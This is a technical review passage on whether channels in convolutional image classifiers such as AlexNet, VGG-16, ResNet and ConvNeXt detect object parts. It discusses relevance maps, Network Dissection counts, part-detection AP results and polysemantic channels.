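For consistency, a further measurement by Dreyer and colleagues points the other way. They calculated how much the channels' scores varied between predictions of the same class. A channel's highest activation varied less than its z+ relevance in all four networks. Their explanation is that a channel tends to activate whenever its feature is present, even if the network doesn't use it. A channel could therefore respond to the head in every photograph of a dog while the score for "dog" depended on it in only some of them. (The scores measure how much a channel contributed, without recording which part it responded to.)

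Which map to use depends on the purpose. If a channel used to locate heads also responds to a tennis ball, that response is a false positive even when it doesn't affect the network's output, so checking how well the channel locates heads requires the activation map. A relevance map is enough to explain why the network classified the image as "dog", because the ball didn't contribute to that result.

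### Example images chosen by activation or by relevance

Early evidence for part detectors came largely from the images that activated each channel most. Achtibat and colleagues propose instead choosing the images in which the channel has the most relevance. Both methods score each image by either the highest value in the channel's map or the sum of its values.

Choosing example images by relevance instead of activation can change what a channel appears to detect. For one channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the images with the highest single activation mostly show dogs' legs with long fur, so a researcher could easily call it a leg detector. The images with the highest relevance show maritime scenes, and on average the channel matters most for classes such as reef coral and scuba divers. Summed activation also picks out maritime scenes, so in this case the misleading label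 comes from using the peak. Summing misleads for another channel, which matters mostly for bow ties and similar clothing. Its peak activations pick out ties, but its summed activations pick out round shapes and the colour orange. For both channels, relevance gave the same theme whether peak or summed values were used.

Another channel, in the second-to-last layer, activates most strongly for brightly coloured cars and for fruit and vegetables with a coarse pattern. The classes for which it is most relevant are alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the alligator image where its relevance is highest, it ranks second in its layer by relevance, with 5.1 per cent of the total, while in the ambulance image that activates it most, it ranks 27th, with 0.8 per cent.

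Ranking images by relevance can reveal a difference between channels that ranking them by activation hides. In the first layer of a ResNet trained on birds, two channels both activate most for green images, but the highest-relevance images for one of them show yellow birds. The filter weights confirm this difference. That channel's weights are strongly negative for blue and hardly negative for red, so it responds to yellow nearly as well as to green. The other channel's weights suppress red, and therefore yellow.

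Across VGG-16's convolutional layers, the two methods usually select different images. Summing the values made the sets more alike, but their average overlap was still below 0.3. Some of this difference is unimportant, especially in the early layers, where a channel that detects red stripes has thousands of almost equally good examples.

Relevance can also be used to select a separate set of examples for each class. One channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer responds to red, and its three most important classes are strawberries, ambulances and hens. The relevant features are the berries in the strawberry images, the stripes in the ambulance images, and the fleshy red growths on the bird's head in the hen images. For this report's question, the colour channel would count as a part detector within the hen class if it found the same growths in every hen.

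Example images can't establish that a channel detects the same object part in every image, however they are chosen. The images with the highest relevance, like those with the strongest activations, are a small selection from the top of a long ranking. They leave out images in which the channel responded to something else and the network didn't use that response, so the channel tends to look more consistent than it is.

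### From a channel to its pixels, and from a region to its channels

CRP starts with a channel and finds the pixels it drew on. Gibaru and Nyiri also ask the reverse question, which is how to find the channels that carry the evidence from a given region, such as the head. They illustrate both with a tiny network that has an output of 6, two hidden units, and a direct connection from one input to the output. The z+ rule divides the 6 like this:

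| Route to the output | Input 1 | Input 2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through hidden unit 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Through hidden unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Directly from input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The bottom row gives the relevances that ordinary LRP reports, which are 2 for input 1, 3 for input 2 and 1 for the bias. The row for a hidden unit shows which inputs its evidence comes from, as a channel relevance map does. Hidden unit 1 has a relevance of 3, of which one third comes from input 1 and two thirds from input 2. The column for an input shows which hidden units carry its evidence. Input 2 has a relevance of 3, of which 2 passes through hidden unit 1 and 1 through hidden unit 2.

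Each cell for a hidden unit is the unit's relevance multiplied by the share of the unit's evidence that comes from the input in that column. For hidden unit 1 and input 2, this is 3 × 2/3 = 2. In an image network the inputs are pixels, and adding the columns for all the pixels in the head gives a single column for the head.

Filling in this table one channel at a time would take 512 backward passes for a layer with 512 channels. Gibaru and Nyiri need one backward pass, which gives the relevance of every unit, and one forward pass per region, which gives the shares. The forward pass starts with 1 at every pixel in the region and 0 everywhere else. Each unit then takes the average of the values below it, weighted by the same z+ proportions that divide the relevance in the backward pass. A value of 0.8 means that 80 per cent of the unit's evidence came from the region.

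### Heads and bodies in 200 photographs

Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to VGG-16 using photographs of cats and dogs from Oxford-IIIT Pet, where each animal is outlined and nearly all have a box around the head. They enlarged the box slightly and counted the animal's pixels inside it as the head and the rest as the body. They kept 200 of 581 photographs, 63 of cats and 137 of dogs. Most of the others were excluded because cropping had cut into the head or because the head or body was too small. The results therefore apply to animals with the whole head and a good part of the body in view.

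In the median photograph the head covered 21 per cent of the image and received 51 per cent of the relevance assigned to pixels. The head had 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and more than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs.

Half of the head's evidence passed through 24 of the 512 channels in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer. In conv4_3, three convolutional layers earlier, half of it passed through 65 channels. The ten conv5_3 channels that carried the most evidence from the head got 76 per cent of their evidence from it. Only three of those ten were also among the ten that carried the most evidence from the body. A second propagation rule, which gives some relevance to negative contributions, produced similar figures. Half of the head's evidence passed through 31 channels, the top ten channels for the head got 73 per cent of their evidence from it, and two of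 those ten were also in the top ten for the body.

If every channel's evidence were spread like the whole relevance map, the leading channels would draw about 51 per cent of it from the head, rather than 76 per cent. The actual figure was above this baseline in all 200 photographs. But part of the excess comes from how the channels were picked. To be among the ten leaders for the head, a channel needs either a lot of relevance or a large share of it in the head, so the selection favours channels with large shares. This would happen even if the shares varied at random, and the size of the effect is unknown.

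The ten leading channels for the head and the ten for the body are mostly different, as Gibaru and Nyiri conclude, but they have three channels in common. Two sets of ten drawn at random from 512 channels would share only 0.2 on average, so the overlap is about 15 times what chance would produce. One plausible reason is that some channels matter a great deal for the whole animal, perhaps because they respond to fur.

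These figures don't show that any channel consistently draws its evidence from the head across photographs. Gibaru and Nyiri ranked the channels separately in each photograph, then took medians across photographs. They don't report how often the same channels ranked highest, and they picture individual top channels for only one cat and one dog. If channels 1 to 10 ranked highest for the head in one photograph of a beagle, channels 11 to 20 in the next, and so on, with each set drawing 76 per cent of its evidence from the head, the medians would be the same even though no channel consistently detected the head. DisParQ makes the same distinction between locality and consistency, with locality allowing a different concept to match the part in each image.

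The table contains the data needed for a proper test of consistency. A researcher could record the share of one channel's relevance that came from the head in every photograph of one breed. If the share stayed near 80 per cent for one channel but varied between 10 and 90 per cent for another, only the first would be consistent. Photographs in which the channel had almost no relevance would need separate treatment, because a large share of a tiny amount means little.

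Gibaru and Nyiri also caution that the shares describe the flow of relevance under a chosen rule and don't test the channels' causal effect. A rule can satisfy conservation by dividing up the whole score and still divide it wrongly. Switching off the leading channels for the head, as Dreyer and colleagues did with their ranked channels, would test whether the output depends on them.

### Nearly the same map for two classes

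A more serious objection to relevance maps is that they can rank pixels almost identically whichever class they are meant to explain. Some of the best evidence for this is in Gibaru and Nyiri's own results. For each of 50 photographs, they made one map for VGG-16's first choice of class and another for its second choice, then compared how the two maps ranked the pixels. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking. The correlation was 0.76 for the basic rule and 1.00, to two decimal places, for the z+ rule and the four other rules they tested.

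If the map for "beagle" and the map for the runner-up rank the pixels identically, neither can show what made the network prefer "beagle". These rules produce such similar maps because the class enters the calculation only at the output layer, through the weights that connect it to the layer below. Below that, the z+ rule divides relevance in the same proportions for every class, and after many layers of averaging hardly any difference remains. The two classes may well be similar, which would explain some agreement, but the basic rule's 0.76 suggests that there were differences to find.

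The basic rule separates the classes best, but it is an unattractive alternative because it is poor at finding the important regions. Gibaru and Nyiri blurred each photograph patch by patch, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant, and measured the difference in how the score changed. The difference was 0.431 for the z+ rule, 0.053 for the basic rule and about zero for a random map. They acknowledge that this kind of test rewards maps that cover the object, so the z+ rule could do well by finding the animal while giving little information about its class.

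The objection has two limits. First, the correlation compares the size of each pixel's relevance but not its sign. This makes no difference for the z+ rule, because its maps here have no negative values. But two of the other rules do produce negative relevance, and a pixel that counted for one class and against the other would look the same in both maps. Second, the correlation compares complete pixel maps. The relevance of individual channels in conv5_3 could differ more between classes, because fewer layers separate them from the output, but Gibaru and Nyiri did not measure that.

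When the backward pass starts from a class score, the head's 51 per cent of the pixel relevance may be nearly the same for the runner-up class, so it is weak evidence about why VGG-16 chose one breed over another. This objection doesn't apply to a map that starts from a channel's own activations, because that map involves no class score. It is therefore more suitable for testing whether a channel responds to the head in every photograph of a dog.

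## How many channels detect a part when tested on whole datasets?

Few channels detect a part across whole datasets, at least in the networks that researchers have tested most thoroughly, which date from 2012 to 2015. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues made the most detailed count, published in 2016 and in a journal version in 2018. They ran two experiments on AlexNet. In the first, they took 105 kinds of part and searched for channels that detect each one. In the second, people judged what each of the 256 channels in the fifth layer responds to in each of 16 classes.

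### From a channel to a part detector

For the first experiment, they used an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained further to detect the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. They took the parts from PASCAL-Part, merged labels that differ only in position, such as a car's front-left and back-left wheels, and dropped parts that were tiny or had ten examples or fewer. This left 105 parts in 16 classes. They counted a cow's head and a horse's head as separate parts and tested each only on images of its own animal, so a channel could count as a detector of cows' heads regardless of how it responded to photographs of cars.

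Every peak in a channel's map counted as a detection, however weak. In the fifth layer, a peak's receptive field covers most of the object, so it is too large to use as the part's box. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore fitted a *box regressor* for each pair of channel and part. This simple formula predicts the centre, width and height of the part's box from the peak's position and the nine activations at and around it. A detection was correct if the predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a labelled one.

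Suppose a channel always responds most strongly at a cow's chin. The regressor can learn to move the box up and resize it to fit the head, and the channel then counts as a head detector. The researchers considered this fair because a channel that responds at the same place on every head detects the head, even if its receptive field fits the head badly.

They made detection easier in other ways too, because they wanted conditions that favoured the discovery of part detectors. They cropped every photograph to the labelled box around the object, plus a narrow margin, and scaled it to a fixed size. The cropping left little background to cause false detections. They also tested on photographs that the network had seen in training.

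Finally, they combined channels. For each part, they used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to search for the set of channels whose pooled detections gave the highest AP. It began with 200 random sets of about five channels each, then recombined the better sets and made random changes for 100 generations. Simpler ways of combining channels did worse. Pooling the channels with the highest individual APs was no better on average than using the best one alone, because the top channels often captured the same appearance of the part. Pooling all 256 produced so many false alarms that the mean AP fell to 9.2 out of 100.

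### How much of the score comes from the help

Without the regressor, the best fifth-layer channel for each part had a mean AP of 6.1, and the channels could detect only large parts such as a cow's torso. The regressor raised the mean to 19.0, and using the best combinations of channels raised it to 24.2.

The regressor therefore tripled the score, and for some parts it probably accounted for most of the score. The evidence comes from AlexNet's first layer, where a channel depends on a square only 11 pixels wide and responds to simple things such as edges and patches of colour, so it cannot detect a torso. This table gives the AP of the best single channel in the first and fifth layers, with regression, and of the best combination in the fifth.

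| Part | Best channel, layer 1 | Best channel, layer 5 | Best combination, layer 5 | Channels combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 | 25 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 | 42 |
| Person head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Person hair | 3.9 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 1 |
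| Aeroplane body | 17.7 | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Cow head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Horse leg | 6.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 | 10 |
| Person foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

A first-layer channel had an AP of 43.1 for the cow's torso with the regressor and zero without it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the regressor enlarged the channel's tiny receptive field to the right size. The cropping probably matters too. If every cow fills its crop, the torso is nearly always in the middle, so the regressor can predict the torso's box fairly well from the location of a peak, even if the peak came from an edge on the cow's back. A high AP for a torso is therefore weak evidence that the channel detects torsos.

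This objection is much weaker for heads and wheels. The best channel for a person's head scored 6.6 in the first layer and 58.2 in the fifth, so nearly all of the fifth-layer score must come from what that channel responds to.

### Thirty-four parts or seventy-one

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as detected if its best combination in the fifth layer had an AP above 30, a threshold they call generous. Of the 105 parts, 34 passed. AP cannot be higher than the share of examples found, so a combination with an AP of 30 has found at least 30 per cent of the heads or wheels but may have missed the rest.

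They also counted the parts for which a combination detected more than half of the examples, regardless of false alarms, and found 71. So for at least 37 parts, the layer has a combination that detects most of the examples but doesn't reach an AP of 30, because it responds to other things too often or ranks those responses too high.

Both numbers are upper bounds for single channels, because channels could be combined. For a person's head, the genetic algorithm chose one channel and found no improvement from adding others. For a cow's head, the best single channel got a failing score of 24.6, and adding 33 more raised it by 17.1 points. Both kinds of result count among the 34 successes, but only the first kind supports the idea that a single channel detects a part.

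Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues list individual results for 27 of the 105 parts. Ten of these pass with a combination in the fifth layer and seven with a single channel. Three of the seven, the bottle's body and the two torsos, pass even with a first-layer channel. That leaves four: the bicycle's wheel, the cat's head, and the person's head and hair. The 27 parts are only examples, so the proportion could differ for the full list, but probably well under 34 parts have a convincing single-channel detector. Even the best of these four has an AP under 60 in photographs cropped to the object.

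### The effect of layer, training and size

The mean AP of the best channel rose from 9.0 in the first layer to 12.4, 16.5, 17.8 and 19.0 in the second through fifth. Some small parts did not follow this trend. The best channel for a cat's eye scored 10.8 in the third layer but 4.3 in the fifth, perhaps because an eye is much smaller than the image area that affects a fifth-layer value.

The training task also made a difference. These are the mean APs of the best combinations in the last convolutional layer of each network they tested:

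| Network | Training | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet, then object detection | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Object detection only | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | Scenes, such as beaches | 18.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, then object detection | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet only | 22.1 |

The scene network scored about six points lower than the network trained to detect objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a network learns parts to the degree that its task requires them. The AlexNet trained only on detection scored almost as low as the scene network, but it had trained on far fewer photographs. Depth alone did not help. VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers to AlexNet's five, scored slightly lower than AlexNet when both had trained only on ImageNet, and scored higher only after both had learned to detect objects.

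Large parts generally scored higher than small ones. Across the 105 parts, AP had a correlation of 0.7 with the part's size relative to the object. The test itself may explain some of this correlation. If a predicted box is 10 pixels too far to the right, a part 100 pixels square still has an IoU of 0.82, but a part 20 pixels square has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as missed. The few exceptions were the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people, which cover only about 20 per cent of the object but reached an AP of around 60.

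Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain the exceptions by how useful these parts are for recognising the object. To measure usefulness, they blacked out one part at a time and recorded how far the network's score for the class fell. The fall had a correlation of 0.65 with AP, which they take as confirmation that networks learn the parts that help them most. But it had a higher correlation, 0.87, with the size of the part, as expected, since blacking out a larger part hides more of the picture. Together with the correlation between size and AP, these figures imply that the correlation between usefulness and AP would be only about 0.1 among parts of equal size. The wheels and heads are therefore better evidence for the explanation than the overall correlation is.

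### What people saw in each channel's strongest images

The first experiment could not identify channels that detect parts PASCAL-Part does not label, such as a car's door handle. In the second, people could name any part they recognised. For each combination of the 256 channels and 16 classes, an annotator looked at the ten objects of the class that activated the channel most, with the active regions highlighted. If at least seven of the ten regions showed the same thing, the annotator named it and said whether it was a part, background or something else. Two experts split the 4,096 questions.

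On average, a class had these results:

| What the strongest responses had in common | Share of channels |
|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% |
| Background, such as grass or road | 3% |
| Something else | 10% |
| Nothing identifiable | 78% |

The annotators could also answer that they were not sure. "Something else" was most often a colour or texture, but it also included pieces of a part, groups of neighbouring parts, and regions half on a part and half on the background. Some of these channels might be consistent, such as one that always responds to the lower edge of a wheel. Even if all of them were, the share would be only 17 per cent.

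Seven per cent is about 18 channels per class, and many of them detect the same parts. The annotators named 59 of the labelled parts and 29 others, or five to six per class, so an average of three channels responded to each part they found.

The annotators judged every channel on every class, including classes in which it hardly responds. A channel that detects dogs' faces would probably count as "nothing identifiable" for buses, bottles, trains and television sets, so the 78 per cent doesn't mean that 78 per cent of the channels never respond to anything recognisable. The averages also don't show how many of the 256 channels match a part in at least one class, because the roughly 290 matches could in principle include every channel at least once or the same 18 channels repeatedly.

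The annotators' judgements were also somewhat uncertain, so the 7 per cent is approximate. In the class that both annotators judged, they chose the same answer in 79 per cent of cases, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues consider high. But most answers were "nothing". If that class had the average mix of answers, two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree about 62 per cent of the time. The annotators' agreement is clearly better than that.

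### Why people found more parts than the AP test

The annotators matched 59 of the 105 parts in PASCAL-Part to at least one channel, while the AP test matched 34. Most of the difference arises because the annotators saw only a channel's ten strongest responses in a class, whereas the AP test ranked all its responses in that class.

A channel whose ten strongest responses to cows include eight heads would pass the human test. But its AP would be very low if only 30 of its next 200 responses were heads and the others were legs, backs and patches of grass. The human test doesn't count those 200 responses, so its result would be the same if 180 of them were heads. The AP test also required a fairly accurate box, while an annotator needed only to recognise the part in the highlighted region.

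The AP test is the more relevant of the two to the claim that a channel responds to the same part in every photograph of a class, because it includes the ordinary photographs.

Only 24 of the 34 parts that passed the AP test also passed the human test. Four of the other ten were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred more precise names, such as "back" or "belly". This suggests that the channels responded to a smaller region, which the box regressor enlarged to a torso. Four more were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which PASCAL-Part labels as parts but few people would. Another was the bottle's body, where the annotators instead named the neck, shoulder and base. The ten were thus mostly very large regions, for which the regressor and the cropping help most.

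Many of the 29 parts without a label were small. The annotators named the hub, spokes and tyre of a bicycle's wheel, a car's grille, and the foreheads of dogs and horses. So channels respond to some small parts, and the low APs for small parts in the first experiment may partly reflect missing labels and strict boxes.

### The channels that matter most for a class

A network has no need to give every channel a nameable job. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore asked whether part channels were more common among those that the network relies on. They set one channel's map to zero, ran the network again, and measured how far the score for the class fell, averaged over the set I of all images of that class:

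δⱼ = (1/|I|) × Σ (score with all channels − score without channel j)

They did this for every channel and called a channel *discriminative* for the class if its δ was more than twice the standard deviation of δ over the 256 channels. On average, nine channels per class passed, but about six would pass even if the values of δ were random and followed a bell curve around zero. A second test shows that the chosen channels do matter. Removing all nine together lowered the average score by 48.6 points, from 69.2 to 20.6, while removing the other 247 lowered it by only 28.8.

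Annotators judged about 40 per cent of these discriminative channels to be part channels, compared with 7 per cent of all channels. Another 30 per cent responded to something else, mostly pieces or groups of parts, while 4 per cent responded to background and 18 per cent to nothing identifiable. The most important channels for the cat class mostly responded to parts of the head, and those for the horse class mostly to parts of the body such as the legs.

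Someone who examines only the channels that affect a classification most will therefore find part channels far more often than someone who picks channels at random. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues offer this as another reason for the widespread belief in part detectors, besides the small number of images that earlier researchers looked at. However, most part channels made little difference when removed alone. Forty per cent of nine channels is about four, which leaves about 14 of the 18 or so part channels in a typical class. This may be because several channels respond to the same part and can replace one another.

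*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a similar pattern in a VGG-16 trained on scenes, where the channels that were important to the most classes also matched labelled concepts best. The most important channels for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which are whole things in a scene rather than parts of an object, as expected from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' idea about the training task.

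### Counts from Network Dissection

Network Dissection, the automatic labelling method of Bau and colleagues, offers a second source of counts. Its dataset has 234 labels for parts, along with colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes. In a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sort the 194 fifth-layer channels that people had been able to describe in an AlexNet trained on scenes:

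| Type of concept | Channels in layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Object | 114 |
| Texture | 23 |
| Scene | 21 |
| Part | 16 |
| Colour | 12 |
| Material | 8 |

Sixteen of 256 is 6 per cent, close to the 7 per cent that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies counted different things. Zhou, Bau and colleagues used a scene network, and their raters saw each channel's strongest images from all classes together. A channel needed only one recognisable theme across those images. If they all showed dogs, the raters did not judge how the channel responded to buses. This explains why they could describe three quarters of the channels, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' annotators found nothing identifiable in 78 per cent of cases.

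In the later study of a scene-trained VGG-16, the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 kinds of part, 12 materials and 8 colours in an automatic count. Two layers earlier, channels matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. These are numbers of distinct concepts, so more than 22 channels in the last layer may have matched parts, since several matched heads.

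Three features of the method make these counts a poor guide to consistency within a class. First, the IoU cut-off is only 0.04, which tends to make the count too high. Second, each channel gets only the label with the highest IoU, which tends to make the count too low. A channel with an IoU of 0.10 for "dog" and 0.09 for "head", for example, counts only as an object detector. Third, the dataset merges part labels across classes, so a cat's left front leg is labelled "leg", as are the legs of horses and people. A channel that detected the legs of every cat and no other animal would be perfectly consistent within its class, but its IoU with "leg" might be too low to count.

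*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the method's results are less impressive than the claims made for it. Even in the ResNet that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable, only a small fraction of the channels had an IoU above 0.04 with any concept. About three quarters of the concepts matched no channel, while "airplane" matched up to 37.

A random mixture of channels can look like a head detector if one examines only its best images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues made random mixtures of the channels in AlexNet's fifth layer and chose the one that best matched heads. The images that activated it most strongly looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single channel.

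### Newer networks

No one appears to have repeated either of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' experiments on a ResNet, ConvNeXt (a convolutional network from 2022) or anything later, using the parts in PartImageNet or PartImageNet++. The figures of 7 per cent of channels and 34 of 105 parts are for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The first experiment also has results for VGG-16, a network from 2014. Later evidence comes from studies that counted something else.

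Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five network designs, the newest being DenseNet, from 2016. ResNet matched the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But ResNet's last layer has many more channels than those of the older designs, and VGG came first when they divided the number of concepts by the number of channels. They also found that adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's activations, sharply reduced the number of matches in AlexNet. Most convolutional networks since 2015 have included that step. These totals combine all types of concept, so they do not show whether the number of channels that detect parts rose or fell.

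The results for ConvNeXt raise a more basic doubt about whether single channels mean anything. The main reason to think they do is that random mixtures of AlexNet's channels match far fewer concepts than the channels themselves. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats this test on three networks trained on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 behaved like AlexNet, but in ConvNeXt the mixtures matched more concepts than the original channels did.

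The likely cause is that, after each block adds its result to its input, ResNet-50 replaces negative values with zero and ConvNeXt does not. That operation acts on each channel separately, so it favours keeping different information in different channels. To test this, the same study trained a ResNet-50 without the operation at the end of its blocks. The modified network still classified 76.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its channels no longer matched more concepts than random mixtures did. Both it and ConvNeXt had far fewer channels that matched any concept than the ordinary ResNet-50 did. In the ordinary ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, the matches were mostly objects and scenes.

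If this also holds for parts, repeating the census on the outputs of ConvNeXt's blocks would probably find few part channels, even if the network as a whole represents parts well. AlexNet would then have been a relatively favourable place to look for part channels, because it has a single chain of layers and sets negative values to zero after every convolution.

More training may also shift channels from parts towards whole objects. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares channels with written descriptions instead of outlined parts. It finds more channels specific to classes of objects and animals in the later layers of one version of ResNet-50, and attributes this to that version's more extensive training. But the labels come from matching channels with text, so they don't show where in a photograph a channel responds.

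PartImageNet++, from Li and colleagues, now makes a proper repeat possible. It has enough labelled photographs of each ImageNet class to test a channel on all of them, instead of only the ten images that activate it most strongly. All the photographs come from ImageNet's training set, so a standard ImageNet classifier would be tested on images it was trained on, as in the AlexNet test.

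## Why does one channel respond to several different things?

One channel in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, whereas the layer's grass channels respond to grass in most outdoor classes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the first channel responds to several kinds of stimulus at once, possibly because of "a higher order stimulus of which humans are not aware". They did not test this suggestion, and it leaves open whether the channel detects several features or only one.

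### Shared channels and unnamed patterns

A channel that responds to several different things probably does so because of *superposition*, which means that a layer represents more features than it has channels, so some features share channels. Suppose a layer has only two channels, A and B, but must represent wheels, leaves and legs. A wheel sets A to 1 and B to 0, a leaf sets A to 0 and B to 1, and a leg sets both to 0.7. Channel A is polysemantic, since it responds to both wheels and legs. But the next layer can still tell the three features apart by computing A − B for wheels, B − A for leaves, and A + B − 1 for legs, with negative results replaced by zero. A leg then gives 0.4 on the leg test, while a wheel or a leaf alone gives zero.

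The scheme fails when a wheel and a leaf appear at the same position. Both channels are then 1, so the next layer detects a leg that isn't there and misses the wheel and the leaf. Superposition therefore causes few errors when the features rarely occur together. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bird's beak and a car's mirror.

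The other possibility is that the channel responds to one visual pattern that has no name. Wheels, legs and paws are all at the bottom of an object, where it meets the ground. A channel that detects a dark shape ending in a patch of shadow might respond to all three. This is only a guess about this channel, but if something like it is true, the channel detects a single pattern, and "wheel, leg, paw" is an imprecise description of it.

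Hesse and colleagues mention another cause of polysemantic channels. A network may represent each feature by a mixture of channels even when it has enough channels for all its features, as ConvNeXt seems to do.

Whatever the cause, a channel that is inconsistent across classes can still be consistent within each one. Superposition does not guarantee this, however. The clash in the example arises only when both features occur at the same position, and a cow's head and legs are in different places. So although they usually appear in the same photograph, a convolutional layer could put both on one channel with little interference, at least until later layers combine the positions.

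### Two routes into one channel

Hesse and colleagues devised a test that helps distinguish the two explanations. If a channel detects the same pattern in two classes, mostly the same channels in the layer below should activate it in both, but if it detects two unrelated things, different channels should.

They first find the classes whose scores depend on the channel. For each class, they calculate how much every channel in the layer below contributes to the channel's activation, averaged over the training images. They then compare the lists of contributions for two classes and call the channel polysemantic for that pair if the cosine similarity is below 0.5.

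In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, channel 1660 matters for digital clocks and for cauliflowers. The similarity between its two lists is 0.47, just under the cut-off. Hesse and colleagues split the channel by making two copies. From the clock copy they removed the connections to lower channels that contributed clearly more for cauliflowers, and from the cauliflower copy they removed those that contributed clearly more for clocks. They then subtracted a third copy, which has only the connections that the first two share, so that the total still equals the original channel.

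They did this for every channel in the layer that met the criterion and tested the copies on images they had not used for the split. A copy's activation averaged 114 or 125 per cent of the original channel's on images of its own class, and −9 or −21 per cent on images of the other class.

These channels therefore have largely separate responses to the two classes, and a test on cauliflowers alone would not reveal the response to clocks. Some of this separation is expected, because Hesse and colleagues chose the connections to produce it. They also summed the contributions over all positions, so the result doesn't show that a channel responds to the same part of every cauliflower.

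Similar routes are stronger evidence that a channel detects a shared pattern than different routes are that it detects unrelated features. A channel for round shapes might respond to wheels through a lower channel for tyres and to oranges through a lower channel for peel. The lists of lower channels for the two responses would have little in common, even though the channel responds to roundness both times.

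### What the strongest images leave out

The wheels, legs and paws come from the AlexNet channel's strongest responses, and weaker responses can come from quite different things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on the same parts of AlexNet. They looked for detectors of whole classes, such as a species of butterfly, rather than object parts. Using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, they recorded the activations of 233 channels in the fifth convolutional layer and about 5,000 units in the two fully connected layers that follow. Each fully connected unit has one value per photograph instead of a map.

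One fully connected unit misses some monarch butterflies, even though 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly show one. Those 59 are only 5 per cent of the collection's 1,241 photographs of monarchs, and the unit's value is zero for 72 of the others.

A lower threshold includes more butterflies but also more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest *informedness*, which is the share of butterflies above the threshold plus the share of other photographs below it, minus 1. The highest value was 0.82, but more than 99 per cent of the photographs above that threshold showed something other than a monarch.

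That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because the collection has about 580 other photographs for every monarch. If only a tenth of them passed the threshold, they would still outnumber the monarchs by more than 50 to 1. An informedness of 0.82 is quite good. The spread among the monarchs matters more for consistency within a class, and their activations run from zero to the top of the unit's range.

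A channel's strongest images and its average response can also suggest different labels. For channel 183 in the fifth convolutional layer, the strongest photograph shows a flat-coated retriever, and people shown artificial images generated to activate the channel also named dogs. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Gale and colleagues found similar disagreements in later networks. They examined the three units that Network Dissection rates as the best bus detectors in two versions of GoogLeNet and one of VGG-16. Zhou and colleagues had required at least 75 per cent of a unit's strongest images to show the labelled object. All three units fell below that threshold, and one scored zero.

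*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) presents a method for labelling channels automatically and tests, in a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, whether the labels also fit images that activate a channel less strongly. For the most interpretable channels, the labels fit the top 0.1 per cent of images by activation well, but even for these channels, many images sampled from the top 1 and 5 per cent showed things only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours fit these wider samples better than labels for more complex concepts did.

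Part of this decline is unavoidable. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, even a perfect detector has only enough examples to fill its top 0.1 per cent, so nine tenths of its top 1 per cent must show something else. The sampled images alone can't show whether there were no more examples or the channel failed to respond to some. Finding out requires measuring the channel's response to images of the concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes such a test. A generator makes new images of a proposed concept, and the score is the share of them that activate the channel above the threshold for its usual top 1 per cent.

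A channel's weaker responses matter because the network uses them too. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides a channel's activations into several ranges and searches for a label for each. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applies this method and then masks one range at a time in the last layer before classification. Masking the lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking only the highest activations. However, the labels for the lower ranges were often uninformative. Some were labels such as "sky or blue", and most channels shared the same ones.

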